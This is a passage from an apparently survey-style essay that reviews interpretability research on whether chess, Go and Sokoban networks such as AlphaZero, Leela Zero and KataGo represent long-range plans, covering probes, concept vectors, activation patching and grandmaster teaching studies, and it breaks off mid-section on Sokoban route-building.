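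The third is Nigel Short's king walk to g5, in which the network chose all four of White's moves. Between these moves, Jan Timman moved a rook to c8, then to e8, and then a bishop to c8. White's first move, Kh2, is the most informative because the network chose it before the walk had begun. If Kh2 is half-move 1, the king reaches g5 at half-move 7, the furthest ahead that Cruz found even faint traces of future moves in T82.

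Monroe and Chalmers chose these positions because the network does well in them, so these examples don't show how often it finds such ideas. Of the three, only the king walk needs anything like a plan. A fortress depends on features of the position that can't change, and a network could learn to recognise it from locked pawns and a well-placed king without considering future moves.

### Can good judgement replace a plan?

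Suppose a network knew the exact value V of every position, meaning the result with best play for whoever is to move. On each turn it could simply play

the legal move m with the highest −V(position after m)

The minus sign is there because the opponent moves next. A player following this rule would play perfect chess, including every move of every sound long plan. To an opponent, the player would seem to be planning very far ahead, even though it would never represent anything beyond the position after its next move.

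Real networks have only estimates of V, but training can carry the benefits of a long plan back to its first move. For example, the value head might learn that Black tends to lose with a weak pawn on c6. A search from a position with White's pawn already on b4 then finds that b5 and the trade on c6 lead there within a few half-moves, and the policy head learns to play b5. White now scores better from positions with the pawn on b4, so the value head rates them higher, and searches from earlier positions start to favour b4. McGrath and colleagues refreshed the network that generated AlphaZero's games after every 1,000 training steps, or about 1,000 times in a full run, which gives a lesson plenty of opportunity to travel back dozens of half-moves. The finished network could play b4, and later b5, because each leads to positions that turn out well, without ever having connected the two moves.

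There is good evidence that networks can play well largely by judging positions. Monroe and Chalmers' network reached a rating of 2385 when it chose moves with its value head and 2347 when it used its policy head, although it may still look ahead inside each evaluation. Stockfish's network provides clearer evidence because it is very shallow and never learned to choose moves. Pálsson and Björnsson found that it still recognises forks, mating attacks and promotions that may be several moves away, which Stockfish's old formula could find only with search.

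The amount of data helps too. If a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½, the results of single games have a standard deviation of roughly 0.4. An average over 10,000 games is accurate to about 0.4 / √10,000 = 0.004, or 0.4 percentage points. Monroe and Chalmers trained on 500 million games, so a network could learn that a pawn on b4 is worth an extra point or two per hundred games in a common structure, even without representing the reason.

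The argument is weaker where general experience suggests the wrong move. A king on f4 is nearly always in great danger while queens and rooks are still on the board, and a network that had learned only this would never have moved the king from h2. To choose Kg3, it must detect that this position is an exception. The obvious explanation is that it looks ahead to the mate that the king will help to give from g5, though it might instead have learned which enemy pieces have to be tied down for a king to be safe in the open.

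Detours raise the same difficulty in quieter positions. Reshevsky's knight went from d2 to e2 by way of b3 and c1. A knight attacks six squares from b3 and only four from c1, so the move to c1 made the knight worse by Stockfish's mobility count. An exact V would still rate the move as good, but a network with rough estimates needs some way to account for the knight moving on. Short look-ahead would be enough here, since the knight reaches e2 on the next turn. Judgement is least reliable when every step looks bad for longer than the network can look ahead. Few strategic plans are like that, and most of the moves in a minority attack, for example, are useful in themselves.

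McGrath and colleagues suggest that quiet positional play does require deep search. Kramnik had the impression that AlphaZero learned tactics first, so they compared its progress from ten sharp openings and ten quiet ones. Between training steps 32,000 and 64,000, it gained 365 rating points in the sharp openings and 343 in the quiet ones. Over the next 64,000 steps, it gained 152 and 123. Their explanation is that an untrained network spreads the search over too many moves for it to go deep, so AlphaZero can't evaluate quiet lines until the network has learned which moves to ignore. They call the evidence circumstantial, and the differences are small. Even if they are right, the depth comes from the search, and the network may learn only the search's results. On balance, judgement combined with a few half-moves of look-ahead seems able to explain most plan-like play, so good strategic moves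 alone are poor evidence of a plan.

### The five tests

AlphaZero passes test 1, the test for long-run features of the position, on king safety and mobility. Their scores rise sharply during training, to well above both baselines. The evidence is patchy for pawn structure, which matters most in the minority attack. Stockfish's network passes only against its own input, the weaker baseline, and the Chess960 study has no baseline, so it can't settle the question.

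None of this work meets test 2, which requires changing the network's representation of a feature and watching which move it chooses. Removing the pawn from b2 comes close, but it changes the board and therefore everything the network computes from it. The steering experiments on caution in T82 come closer, but they used directions derived from move choices rather than from probes for king safety.

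The network's choices in the king walk are consistent over four turns. Tests 4 and 5 are still unmet, though, because Monroe and Chalmers did not look for a lasting aim in the network's activations or alter one to see whether the later moves would change.

Test 3 requires a future configuration, which the chosen concepts mostly don't describe. Stockfish's formula describes the pawns as they stand, so a probe trained on it can find a weak pawn but not one that White intends to create. McGrath and colleagues labelled some positions by whether the next move in the game was a capture on a given square, but that reaches only one half-move ahead. Later work took its concepts from AlphaZero's search, which plays out much longer lines.

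## Do the concepts extracted from AlphaZero amount to plans?

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched for what they call dynamic concepts, which explain why AlphaZero prefers one sequence of moves to another. Probes for king safety or weak pawns, by contrast, test for concepts that people defined in advance, one position at a time. The work began as the 2023 preprint that supplied the broad definition of a plan quoted earlier. After extracting the concepts, the researchers tried to teach them to four of the world's best players.

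One of Schut and colleagues' examples looks very much like a strategic plan. White's queen and rooks are aimed at a weakened black king on f8, and most players would keep attacking by taking on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero instead withdraws the queen to c1 to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board. This eases the pressure on Black's king and gives Black time to improve, but according to Schut and colleagues, no other plan keeps White's advantage. It is less clear whether the concept they extracted represents that plan.

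### From lines of play to a vector

The method has five steps:

1. Go through AlphaZero's games and keep the positions where two versions of the network, 75 rating points apart, prefer different moves. This favours ideas that AlphaZero learned late in training.
2. Run the search from one of these positions and take the line it prefers. In the preprint, Schut and colleagues used lines of 5 or 10 half-moves.
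3. Take worse lines from the same search tree. A line qualifies if it falls short by 0.20 in value, by 10% in visits, or both. Some worse lines leave the preferred line at the first half-move and others later.
4. Record the network's activations, in one layer, for every position on these lines.
5. Find a vector that scores higher on the preferred line than on the worse ones at every depth, with as few non-zero entries as possible.

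For one preferred and one worse line, the last step is this optimisation:

minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |vₙ|

subject to v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) for every half-move t up to T

Here z⁺(t) is the list of activations after half-move t of the preferred line, z⁻(t) is the same for the worse line, and T is the length of the lines. If a concept concerns only the player to move, the comparison uses every second half-move.

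A toy network with three activations shows how it works.

| After half-move | Preferred line | Worse line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 2, 1) | (2, 2, 1) | (1, 0, 0) |
| 3 | (4, 1, 2) | (2, 3, 2) | (2, −2, 0) |
| 5 | (5, 2, 4) | (2, 1, 5) | (3, 1, −1) |

The problem as written above has a useless solution, a vector of zeros, because ties satisfy the constraints. Requiring the preferred line to lead by at least 1 each time rules this out. The vector (1, 0, 0) gives leads of 1, 2 and 3. The vector (2, 0.5, 0) also works, with leads of 2, 3 and 6.5, but its entries add up to 2.5 instead of 1, so the optimisation returns (1, 0, 0). If the first activation grew with White's control of the c-file, a researcher might name the concept after that.

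The actual concept vectors have 16,384 entries and come from layer 19, at the end of the network's main body, and layer 23, in its policy head. Schut and colleagues chose these layers because positions from AlphaZero's games occupy more independent directions there than positions from grandmaster games (8,269 against 7,857 in layer 19). With so many entries and at most a few dozen comparisons from one starting position, some vector will nearly always fit them all. Schut and colleagues accept that some candidate vectors apply to only one position and rely on later filters to remove them.

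### Active and prophylactic planning

A search may prefer a line because it increases something good, such as the activity of White's pieces, which Schut and colleagues call active planning. In prophylactic planning, the preferred line avoids something the worse line would cause, such as the loss of a piece. The search may also choose arbitrarily between two equally good lines, but the required gaps in value or visits remove most such pairs.

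The distinction matters for the minority attack, where White wants the black pawn to become weak and Black wants to prevent it. Schut and colleagues reverse the inequality for a prophylactic concept, but this only changes the vector's sign. If v solves the active version of a problem, −v solves the prophylactic version and has the same total size. In the toy example, (1, 0, 0) could stand for something White increases and (−1, 0, 0) for something White avoids. The data would fit both equally well, so a person has to decide which description is right.

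The word "increase" also overstates what the constraints require. They compare two lines at the same depth, so the score on the preferred line could fall throughout, as long as it stayed above the score on the worse line.

### A check on known themes

Schut and colleagues first checked their optimisation on concepts that already had labels. One source of labels was the Strategic Test Suite, which Dann Corbit and Swaminathan Natarajan began in about 2008 to test chess programs. According to jomega's *Strategic Test Suite (STS)*, the suite has 1,500 positions, 100 for each of 15 themes. The themes include the six that Lomasov and colleagues probed for, as well as undermining, king activity and avoiding pointless exchanges. Each position has a best move worth 10 points and some alternatives worth less.

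The theme closest to the minority attack is the advance of the a-, b- or c-pawn. In Strategic Test Suite's *9. Advancement of a/b/c Pawns*, the aims of this advance include gaining space on the queenside and opening files by exchanging pawns. Other themes need only a single move. For example, Strategic Test Suite's *4 square vacancy* (2009) is about occupying an empty square near the opponent's territory.

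The Strategic Test Suite contains less long-range planning than its name suggests. According to its home page, most of the positions offer an immediate, short-term advantage, which its creators call "tactical Strategy". They left out ordinary plans that brought no clear gain in evaluation. Natarajan kept a position only if the best move scored more than 0.20 above the second best, and Corbit then checked it with hours of computer analysis. Reshevsky's quiet pawn move to h3 would probably have failed this filter.

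Programmers argued about this selection when the second theme came out. The programmer of Cray Blitz, an older chess program, wanted to remove positions where one move was clearly best, because good positional moves are usually only slightly better than the alternatives. He also thought a true positional test should depend on knowledge rather than depth of search. Blass replied in *'STS' Test Suite (v2.0)* that search can make up for missing knowledge. A program may score passed pawns highly but not detect a pawn that could become one. It will still find the right move if it searches far enough to reach a position where the pawn has passed. Corbit went further, arguing that strategy is "just very deep tactics."

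On the suite's themes, the vectors satisfied 92% of the constraints (90% in layer 23), with individual themes ranging from 90% to 100%. A random vector would satisfy about half on average, so the optimisation can find a direction associated with a labelled theme. But because of how Corbit and Natarajan chose the positions, the result provides little evidence about plans that take dozens of half-moves.

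Schut and colleagues also pushed the network's activations along a theme's vector to see whether it would solve more of the suite. The network solved about 59% of the positions. A perfect score is unrealistic, because jomega found that Stockfish 14, with three seconds per position, missed the listed best move in 220 of the 1,500. The share the network solved fell when the push was large, but this is weak evidence that the vectors matter to it, since random changes often ruined T82's play too.

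### Which concepts can another network learn?

Schut and colleagues tested whether a candidate concept applied beyond one position by looking for other positions, which they call prototypes, where the same vector scored the preferred line above a worse one. For each concept, they chose as a student the latest training version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained the student to copy the final version's move probabilities on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest.

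This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. A novelty filter then removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates. To measure novelty, Schut and colleagues tried to rebuild each concept's vector from directions found in AlphaZero's games and, separately, from directions found in human games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions gave the closer match, no matter how many directions they used.

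In the examples that Schut and colleagues plot, students that made 50 passes through a small set of prototypes did as well on new prototypes as AlphaZero had after 10,000 to 250,000 training steps of self-play. Students that trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less, which shows that the prototypes have something useful in common.

However, students that trained on prototypes also improved more on the random positions. Some of the benefit must therefore have been general, perhaps because the prototypes were harder or more instructive. The students also learned only which move to play in each position, so they could do well without learning to carry out the rest of the line.

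### Provoking a pawn to h6

One of the surviving concepts appears in a position where White is about to play move 9. A grandmaster in the study chose to develop a bishop to e3, a natural move. AlphaZero puts the bishop on g5 first. If Black attacks it by pushing a pawn to h6, the bishop retreats to e3. This reaches the same position as the grandmaster's move, except that Black's pawn is on h6 instead of h7.

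This small difference decides whether a later queen sacrifice works. Counting the bishop's move to g5 as half-move 1, AlphaZero's line continues:

- Black castles at half-move 4.
- The players exchange knights on d4, and White's queen takes a pawn there at half-move 7.
- Black's other knight jumps to g4, which uncovers a bishop's attack on the queen.
- White ignores the threat and takes the knight at half-move 9. Black takes the queen, and White takes the bishop at half-move 11.

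White has given up the queen for a knight, a bishop and a pawn. By the usual count, the queen is worth 9 points and the knight and bishop together are worth 6. Schut and colleagues judge that White is nevertheless better, because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king vulnerable, and that White would be losing if the pawn were on h7.

*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on Lichess, gives a less spectacular reason for the bishop's detour. If the bishop goes straight to e3, Black can exchange knights on f3, move the other knight to h5 and push the f-pawn to f5 with a good position. That advance is not as strong with the pawn on h6. The weakness on h6 can therefore help White in several continuations, so it is more like a strategic aim than a step in one combination.

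It is a bit like a smaller minority attack, because White creates a lasting pawn weakness and exploits it later. But the weakness appears at half-move 2 and the sacrifice at half-move 9, far sooner than the matching steps in Reshevsky's game.

Another puzzle for the same concept begins with White's queen moving to d2. White later sacrifices the b-pawn in front of his own king, at half-move 11, and AlphaZero's line runs to half-move 23. A grandmaster explained that the queen's move stops a black knight from reaching e4, protects f4 and prepares for the pawn sacrifice. Only the last reason involves looking far ahead. The other two would justify the move even if White had no sacrifice in mind.

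Schut and colleagues describe both puzzles as quiet improvements that prepare an unusual long-term sacrifice, but they say it is not immediately clear exactly what the examples share. To learn more, they graphed the concept's links to human-labelled concepts. The graph connects it to White's space, a strategic factor, and to recapturing, which usually takes a single half-move. These links fit the puzzles reasonably well but leave the concept's meaning rather vague.

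### Teaching the grandmasters

The preprint names the four grandmasters as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first had about two hours to solve puzzles from three or four concepts. They then spent an hour studying AlphaZero's lines for the same puzzles, and two hours on new puzzles from the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. A correct move with the wrong reasoning counted as a mistake.

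| Grandmaster | Solved before study | Solved after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The total rose from 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). Scores improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

Schut and colleagues report a statistically significant average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small. Eight concepts showed gains, three showed no change and two showed losses, for a net gain of 11 puzzles. These results imply a standard error across concepts of at least 0.32, which makes the average gain at most 2.7 standard errors instead of seven. A gain that large would still be unlikely by chance, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the reported figures imply.

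It is also hard to tell what the grandmasters learned. All four studied AlphaZero's lines, and no comparison group studied lines from unrelated positions. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the first puzzles may have prompted the players to look for stranger moves, although they think players this strong do so anyway. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* also argues that grandmasters often know an idea and notice it in a position, but reject it because they miss a crucial move several turns later. In that case they already had the concept and lacked the calculation. With the bishop's move to g5, for example, provoking a pawn weakness is a familiar idea, and the queen sacrifice is the hard part.

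### Comparing pairs of lines in Leela

*Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (Poupart, 2024) extended the approach to Leela. Poupart trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks activations into features, on an older, convolutional Leela network, using positions from computer chess tournaments. On average, about 73 of the autoencoder's 2,048 features were active. Other researchers later trained sparse autoencoders for BT4 and Maia-3.

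Each training example joined the activations for the starting position to those for a position further along one of two lines of play. One line used the best move at every step, and the other used worse moves. Poupart chose these moves from the network's outputs rather than a full tree search, so the lines depend more directly on what the network computes.

The autoencoder had to sort its features into two groups. The common features, c, should describe what the two lines share, and the differentiating features, d, should describe what sets them apart. An extra penalty encourages this:

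penalty = sum of |c⁺ − c⁻| + sum of |d⁺ × d⁻|

The plus signs refer to the better line and the minus signs to the worse one. The first sum is zero if the common features have the same values in both lines. The second is zero if no differentiating feature is active in both. For instance, the second sum is 0 when d⁺ = (3, 0) and d⁻ = (0, 1), but 3 when d⁻ is changed to (1, 1).

If the separation worked, a probe should tell the better line from the worse one using the differentiating features, but do no better than guessing using the common ones. Poupart tested this on new positions. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, and random guessing would give about 0.5.

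| Features the probe could use | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Common | 0.537 |
| Differentiating | 0.566 |
| Both | 0.578 |

Poupart writes that the common features did better, but by the reported scores they did worse. Either way, the two groups are nearly equal and barely better than guessing. The autoencoder learned little about what makes one line better than another, at least in a form that a simple probe could use.

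The individual features are not much more promising as evidence of plans. Poupart picked out one that seems to concern protecting pieces and another that seems to concern threats by a rook. These are useful chess ideas, but mostly tactical. Other features responded to one particular square, such as a1, or to a single line in the data, much like entries in a lookup table, and Poupart considers such features unwanted. The sanity checks give little reason to accept the paper's description of its results as features linked to the network's plans.

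### A valued feature or an intended course?

The concepts from AlphaZero are better supported than Poupart's, but they also do not link the present position to the future. Jenner and colleagues' probe had to find half-move 3 in the activations for the current board. Scoring half-move 5 with Schut and colleagues' vector is easier, because the search has already chosen the moves up to that point and the network is processing the resulting board. A high score may only mean that this later board has some desirable feature.

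The method also can't compare the two lines at their common starting point, because the activations there are identical. So it can't show that, before White moves, the network already represents a configuration that doesn't exist yet, which the third of the five tests for a plan requires.

Another difficulty is that the line the search prefers usually leads to positions with a higher value for the player, so a vector that measured only how well White stood would satisfy many of the constraints. The teaching experiment partly guards against this. Such a vector would fit almost any position from AlphaZero's games, so its prototypes should teach a student no more than random positions do. But a vector for active pieces or a vulnerable enemy king could be specific enough to pass the filters and still be only a feature that AlphaZero values.

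However, one vector can connect positions with different pieces and different moves, and it has to fit several positions along each line, so it is more abstract than a trace of the rook's move to h4. A student network and, to some extent, grandmasters could also use the examples to choose better moves in positions they had not seen. This would be surprising if the vectors were arbitrary, so it is good evidence that AlphaZero's network has reusable knowledge about the kinds of position in which particular long-range ideas work.

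People supplied much of the rest of the plan, though. Schut and colleagues described the concepts, and the grandmasters explained the purpose of the moves. The search supplied the moves. The amplification test measured whether the network solved positions from the test suite, so it doesn't show whether changing one of the new concepts would redirect a whole series of moves.

Schut and colleagues also look for one concept per plan, though they note that a plan may involve several. White's needs change during a minority attack, so a single vector that has to favour the right line at every half-move could easily miss the plan. For example, a vector for active pieces would count against a detour like that of Reshevsky's knight.

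## What has been found inside Go networks?

Go looks like a good place to search for long-range plans. A game lasts hundreds of moves and stones stay where players put them, so an early choice can matter until the end. Go also has the ladder, a standard sequence of moves that runs far longer than anything researchers have traced in Leela. Go players count each stone as one move, so one move in Go corresponds to a half-move in chess.

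Black and White take turns placing stones on the points of a 19-by-19 grid. The empty points next to a stone are its liberties, and connected stones form a group and share their liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group. Under the rules used in *ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019), Facebook's reimplementation of AlphaZero, a player's score is the number of points they occupy or surround at the end. Territory is the empty area a player controls. Influence is the effect stones have at a distance, as when a wall of stones faces the open centre. A player who builds influence now to make territory later has a strategic plan in the same sense as the minority attack in chess, because the influence can help in many ways.

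### A long line with almost no choices

A ladder begins when the attacker leaves a stone with a single liberty, a threat called atari. The defender can extend by adding a stone, but the group then has only two liberties. The attacker fills one of them, putting the group in atari again. The chase zigzags diagonally across the board until it reaches the edge, where the attacker captures the whole group. If one of the defender's stones, called a ladder breaker, lies in the path, the defender connects to it and escapes.

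A forum post by xela in the Go discussion *How LZ reads out ladders* says that a ladder across the whole board takes about 60 half-moves. Facebook AI (2019) says that beginners typically understand ladders and that human players commonly look 30 or more moves ahead.

That is longer than Reshevsky's 27 half-moves from b4 to b5, but the ladder is still tactical. Each side has one sensible move per turn, so the players have a single line to follow instead of the thousands that Myagmarsuren's replies could have produced. The outcome often depends on one distant stone, and a player can find that stone by looking along the diagonal, without imagining any of the moves. A network that judges ladders correctly may therefore respond to something 60 half-moves away without a strategic plan, or even without looking ahead.

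Ladders are surprisingly hard for networks to learn. Tian and colleagues report that their program learned ladder moves slowly and never fully mastered them. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, avoided much of the problem in the program KataGo by computing ladders with ordinary code and including the results in the network's input.

### How Leela Zero detects a ladder breaker

Leela Zero, a Go program separate from the chess program Leela, gets no such help. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (Haoxing Du, 2023) studied its largest network, which has 40 layers. Each layer has 256 channels, and each channel holds one number for every point on the board.

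Du first read moves from each layer with a version of the logit lens, as Sandmann and colleagues later did in chess. The shape of the board was recognisable from the first layer, and the best moves stood out by about layer 10, but the output came close to the final output only after layer 30. Du measured only how much each layer's output differed from the final output, so this part of the study doesn't show how well the intermediate layers would play.

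For the ladder experiments, Du made 50 pairs of boards that differed in whether there was a breaker. The network gave the ladder move an average probability of 39.7% without a breaker and 3.4% with one (these are averages of log probabilities, converted back). Du then patched activations from the board with the breaker into the board without it, and measured

effect = (patched − no breaker) / (breaker − no breaker)

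where each term is the log probability of the ladder move. An effect of 0% means that the copied activations made no difference, and 100% means that they had the same effect as a real breaker.

Copying channel 118 in layers 0 to 4, which changes only 5 × 19 × 19 = 1,805 numbers, had an effect of 79.9%. On Du's averages, that lowers the probability of the ladder move from 39.7% to about 5.6%. The next most important channel had an effect of 15.7%, which would lower the probability to about 27%.

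Channel 118 seems to detect the distant stone, while other parts of the network seem to determine whether that stone matters. The channel does not detect the ladder itself. When Du moved a black stone so that there was no longer a ladder, the network's choice of move changed completely but the channel stayed nearly the same. How the channel gets its information is less clear. Du found 154 combinations of layer and channel that help to form it, but together they accounted for an effect of only 31.5%.

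The early timing is good evidence that the network uses a shortcut. Information in this network can travel at most two points per layer. In one of Du's examples, it needs at least four layers to get from the breaker to the ladder move, so the breaker must be about eight points away. A ladder takes four half-moves to advance one step along the diagonal, so it would reach the breaker after roughly 30 half-moves. The first five layers contain only about ten rounds of computation between neighbouring points, too few to play out the chase one stone at a time.

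Du did find a few channels that looked as if they were playing out the ladder, but they turned out not to affect the choice of move. The study concludes that Leela Zero reads ladders with simple heuristics and without internal search. This is a reasonable conclusion for the ladders Du tested, which were a narrow set:

- All of them ran in one direction, from the upper right to the lower left. Follow-up work found similar early channels for the other three directions.
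- They had only two starting lengths, because the network judged shorter and longer ones much worse.
- Du describes the simplest breaker as a single stone in the ladder's path. Breakers in real games can be far more complicated, and a shortcut that works for one stone may not work for them.

Du's problem has a shortcut, unlike the filtered chess puzzles that Jenner and colleagues used. The absence of search in simple ladders is therefore weak evidence about what Leela Zero does in a complicated fight, where no single stone decides the outcome.

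### Ladders without search

Go players had already tested Leela Zero's ladder reading by looking at its outputs. xela ran seven versions of the network on two similar positions, one where White should start a ladder and one where a ladder breaker makes this a mistake. The table shows the probability each version assigned, before any search, to starting the ladder.

| Network | Layers | Ladder works | Ladder fails |
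|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 5 | 28% | 29% |
| 57 | 5 | 54% | 57% |
| 91 | 6 | 53% | 54% |
| 116 | 10 | 50% | 47% |
| 157 | 15 | 88% | 93% |
| 173 | 20 | 78% | 82% |
| 258 | 40 | 97% | 3% |

Only the largest network distinguished the two positions. The three middle-sized ones still chose the failing ladder after 2,000 steps of search, because the search stopped following the ladder before it reached the breaker.

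xela suggests that a 20-layer network is not quite big enough to take in the whole board. But the breaker is only 12 points from the first ladder move, a distance that information can cover in six layers. The smaller networks also came earlier in training, so experience may matter as much as size. And the two positions differ in several corner stones, so the largest network could be responding to a familiar arrangement of corners. Another player proposed moving the breaker one point at a time to find out, which would be a much better test.

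Dave Sigaty, replying to xela, found a case where a later network went wrong. White had started a working ladder, and Sigaty gave Black a stone in the opposite corner that broke it. Leela Zero's preferred reply did not repair the ladder. In 1.3 million steps of search after that reply, it tried escaping with the laddered stone only three times. Its estimate of White's chances dropped once Sigaty played the escape on the board. KataGo, which receives ladder information as input, handled the same position within 252 steps.

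Playing a stone that breaks a ladder and also gains something in its own corner is closer to strategy than reading the ladder is, because the player has to connect two distant parts of the board. Leela Zero could evaluate the ladder when it was the obvious issue in the position, but it did not use that evaluation in a fight elsewhere.

### Matching activations to players' words

In *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, Tomlin, He and Klein (2022) looked for broader ideas using comments that volunteers had written to help other players improve. They collected 458,182 comments from 9,524 full-size games and picked out the 30 most common Go terms. For each term, they trained probes to predict from a network's activations whether the comment on a position would contain it. They probed every layer of two networks, ELF OpenGo and a weaker one trained to imitate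 human moves.

The scores below come from ELF OpenGo's best layer for each word. A score of 0.5 is chance. A score of 0.77 means that, given one position whose comment contains the word and one whose comment doesn't, the probe ranks the first higher 77% of the time.

| Word | Rough meaning | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Pincer | attack on a stone approaching the corner | 0.91 |
| Fuseki | the opening | 0.84 |
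| Moyo | a large sphere of influence | 0.77 |
| Influence | long-range effect of stones | 0.74 |
| Thickness | strength of a group | 0.74 |
| Atari | threat to capture | 0.73 |
| Eye | empty space surrounded by one side | 0.73 |
| Territory | empty space one side controls | 0.66 |
| Cut | move that separates two groups | 0.65 |

Probes predicted strategic words about as well as words for local tactics. Influence and moyo were slightly easier to predict than atari, while territory scored about the same as cut. Words for opening patterns scored highest, perhaps because a probe can use the number of stones to detect that the game has just begun. The number of stones could also help a probe predict moyo, since players are more likely to discuss large frameworks before the board fills up.

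Tomlin and colleagues also wrote rules to detect walls, cuts, eyes and possible ladder moves directly from the board. Probes found these patterns much more easily, with an average score of 0.98 in ELF OpenGo, and found them best in early layers. Ladders were the hardest of the four to find. Probes found most of the words from comments best in middle or late layers, so the network seems to compute something related to those words that is less obvious in the raw position.

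The comments are a noisy record of the board because people often don't mention things that every player can see. Some ordinary words were also easy to predict, such as "opponents", which scored 0.89. Tomlin and colleagues also compared the imitation network with an untrained copy, and the Go terms were significantly easier to predict from the trained network.

This is modest evidence that the network meets the first test of a plan, which is representing long-range features. It doesn't show that the network uses them, since Tomlin and colleagues changed nothing inside it. It also doesn't identify an aim, since a commentator may mention a moyo because Black is building one, because White should invade it, or because Black has just wasted it.

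### Distant stones and the final board

More recent networks are better at connecting distant parts of the board. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) compared two ten-layer networks trained on a million human games, one purely convolutional and one with attention in three of its layers. They froze each network and trained a small extra output to predict whether the defender would escape from a ladder. It was right on 59.15% of new ladders with the convolutional network and 80.01% with the attention network. Half the ladders were escapes, but the test counted uncertain answers as mistakes, so a score near 50% does not necessarily mean guessing.

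The longer reach of attention probably explains part of the gain. Comparison with an untrained network that has the same attention layers would help show how much the network had learned about ladders. Ju and colleagues also show examples where attention picks out living stones across the board, unsettled territory, or a distant stone that decides a ladder. They chose these examples from particular layers and heads, and did not test whether these attention patterns affect the network's choice of move.

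Strong Go networks can still misjudge large groups. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes how a human expert beat several top programs, including KataGo, by getting them to form a ring of stones and then slowly surrounding it. David Wu, who wrote KataGo, suggested in a comment on Du's post that the networks count the same partial eye repeatedly as information passes round the ring. If so, they judge the group by adding up local information, which fails on an unusual shape. In Ju and colleagues' tests, which started from positions with such rings, an attacking program succeeded in 70.44% of games against the convolutional network and 23.91% against the one with attention.

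KataGo's forecast of the final board comes closer to a representation of long-range strategy. Wu trained the network to predict who will own each point when the game ends, which may be hundreds of half-moves away. Different move orders can lead to the same ownership, so the forecast has some of the abstraction that the third test requires. Making this forecast also helps the network learn. In training runs of about two days, removing the ownership and score predictions lowered the network's rating by 190 points, while removing a separate prediction of the opponent's next move lowered it by 74.

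KataGo was trained explicitly to make these predictions, so finding them in its activations would not show that it had learned to plan on its own. But in his comment on Du's post, Wu describes an earlier network that was trained only to predict the next human move and still developed activations that looked very much like a map of future territory. Evidently, a network can learn to forecast territory without being trained to do so.

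A forecast of ownership leaves out much of a plan. Suppose Black can secure either the left side or the right, but not both. The forecast may show each side as half Black's, but not show that taking one means giving up the other. It also combines the likely effects of both players' moves, so a point marked for Black may be one Black is working to get or one White has no reason to contest.

*Demystifying MuZero Planning* (Guei, Ju and colleagues, 2024) decoded future boards more directly. MuZero is a successor to AlphaZero that learns its own model of how moves change the position. On a 9-by-9 Go board, the decoded positions were accurate a few moves ahead but blurry by move 20. However, the researchers gave the model each move in turn, as a search outside the network does in normal play. The experiment shows that the network can track a line of play, but not that it comes up with one while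 processing a single position.

No published study appears to have found a whole-board plan inside a Go network, or to have shown that one represents particular future moves and uses them to choose its present move, as Jenner and colleagues showed for Leela. Recent studies have different goals. *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game* (2023) breaks KataGo's evaluation down into the effects of combinations of stones already on the board. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) uses KataGo's ownership forecasts to measure how much distant groups depend on one another. Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, find concepts that help explain why one move is better than another, but say their measure does not test whether these concepts match the engine's internal reasoning.

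## Have longer plans been found in networks for other games?

The best evidence of long plans inside a game-playing network comes from Sokoban, a puzzle with no opponent. Researchers have found that the network stores routes dozens of steps ahead, worked out how it builds them, and redirected it by editing the stored routes. Hex and Dota 2 are more like chess because they have opponents, but the evidence there is weaker because researchers only read the networks' activations without changing them.

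### Routes stored on the Sokoban board

In Sokoban, the player moves around a warehouse and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a network that plays on an 8-by-8 grid with four boxes and four targets. The network has no built-in model of the rules and uses no outside search, yet it solved 97.3% of new levels.

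The network has three convolutional layers and runs through them three times before each step. Unlike Leela's network, it has a memory. Each layer keeps 32 numbers for every square and carries them over to the next step.

To test whether these numbers contain a plan, Bush and colleagues let the network finish thousands of levels. Afterwards, they labelled every square, at every step, with the direction in which a box would next leave it, or "never" if no box would. They similarly labelled each square with the direction from which the player would next enter it. They then used a probe to predict each square's label from only the 32 numbers stored for that square.

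For box pushes, the probe's F1 score in the second layer was between 0.91 and 0.93 for each of the four directions. When the probe was given the raw contents of the same square instead, it scored 0 for three directions and 0.31 for the fourth. That baseline is weak, since one square contains little information about where a box will go. When the probe could use a 3-by-3 patch, its scores on raw input rose to between 0.40 and 0.42, while its scores on the network's activations hardly changed. The network apparently gathers information from across the board and stores the result on the squares it concerns.

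The timing of the moves is much harder to read from the network. Bush and colleagues trained larger probes to predict the player's action a fixed number of steps later, up to 10, but these did only slightly better than probes trained on the raw board. The plan therefore shows where each box should go but usually leaves open which box goes first, a little like the flexible move order of the minority attack.

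### How a route grows and changes

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, reverse-engineered a network of the same design and found they could read the plan without a probe. Of the network's 96 channels, 59 record planned movement. For example, a high value on a square in a "box right" channel means the player will push a box to the right from there.

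The network builds a route in stages:

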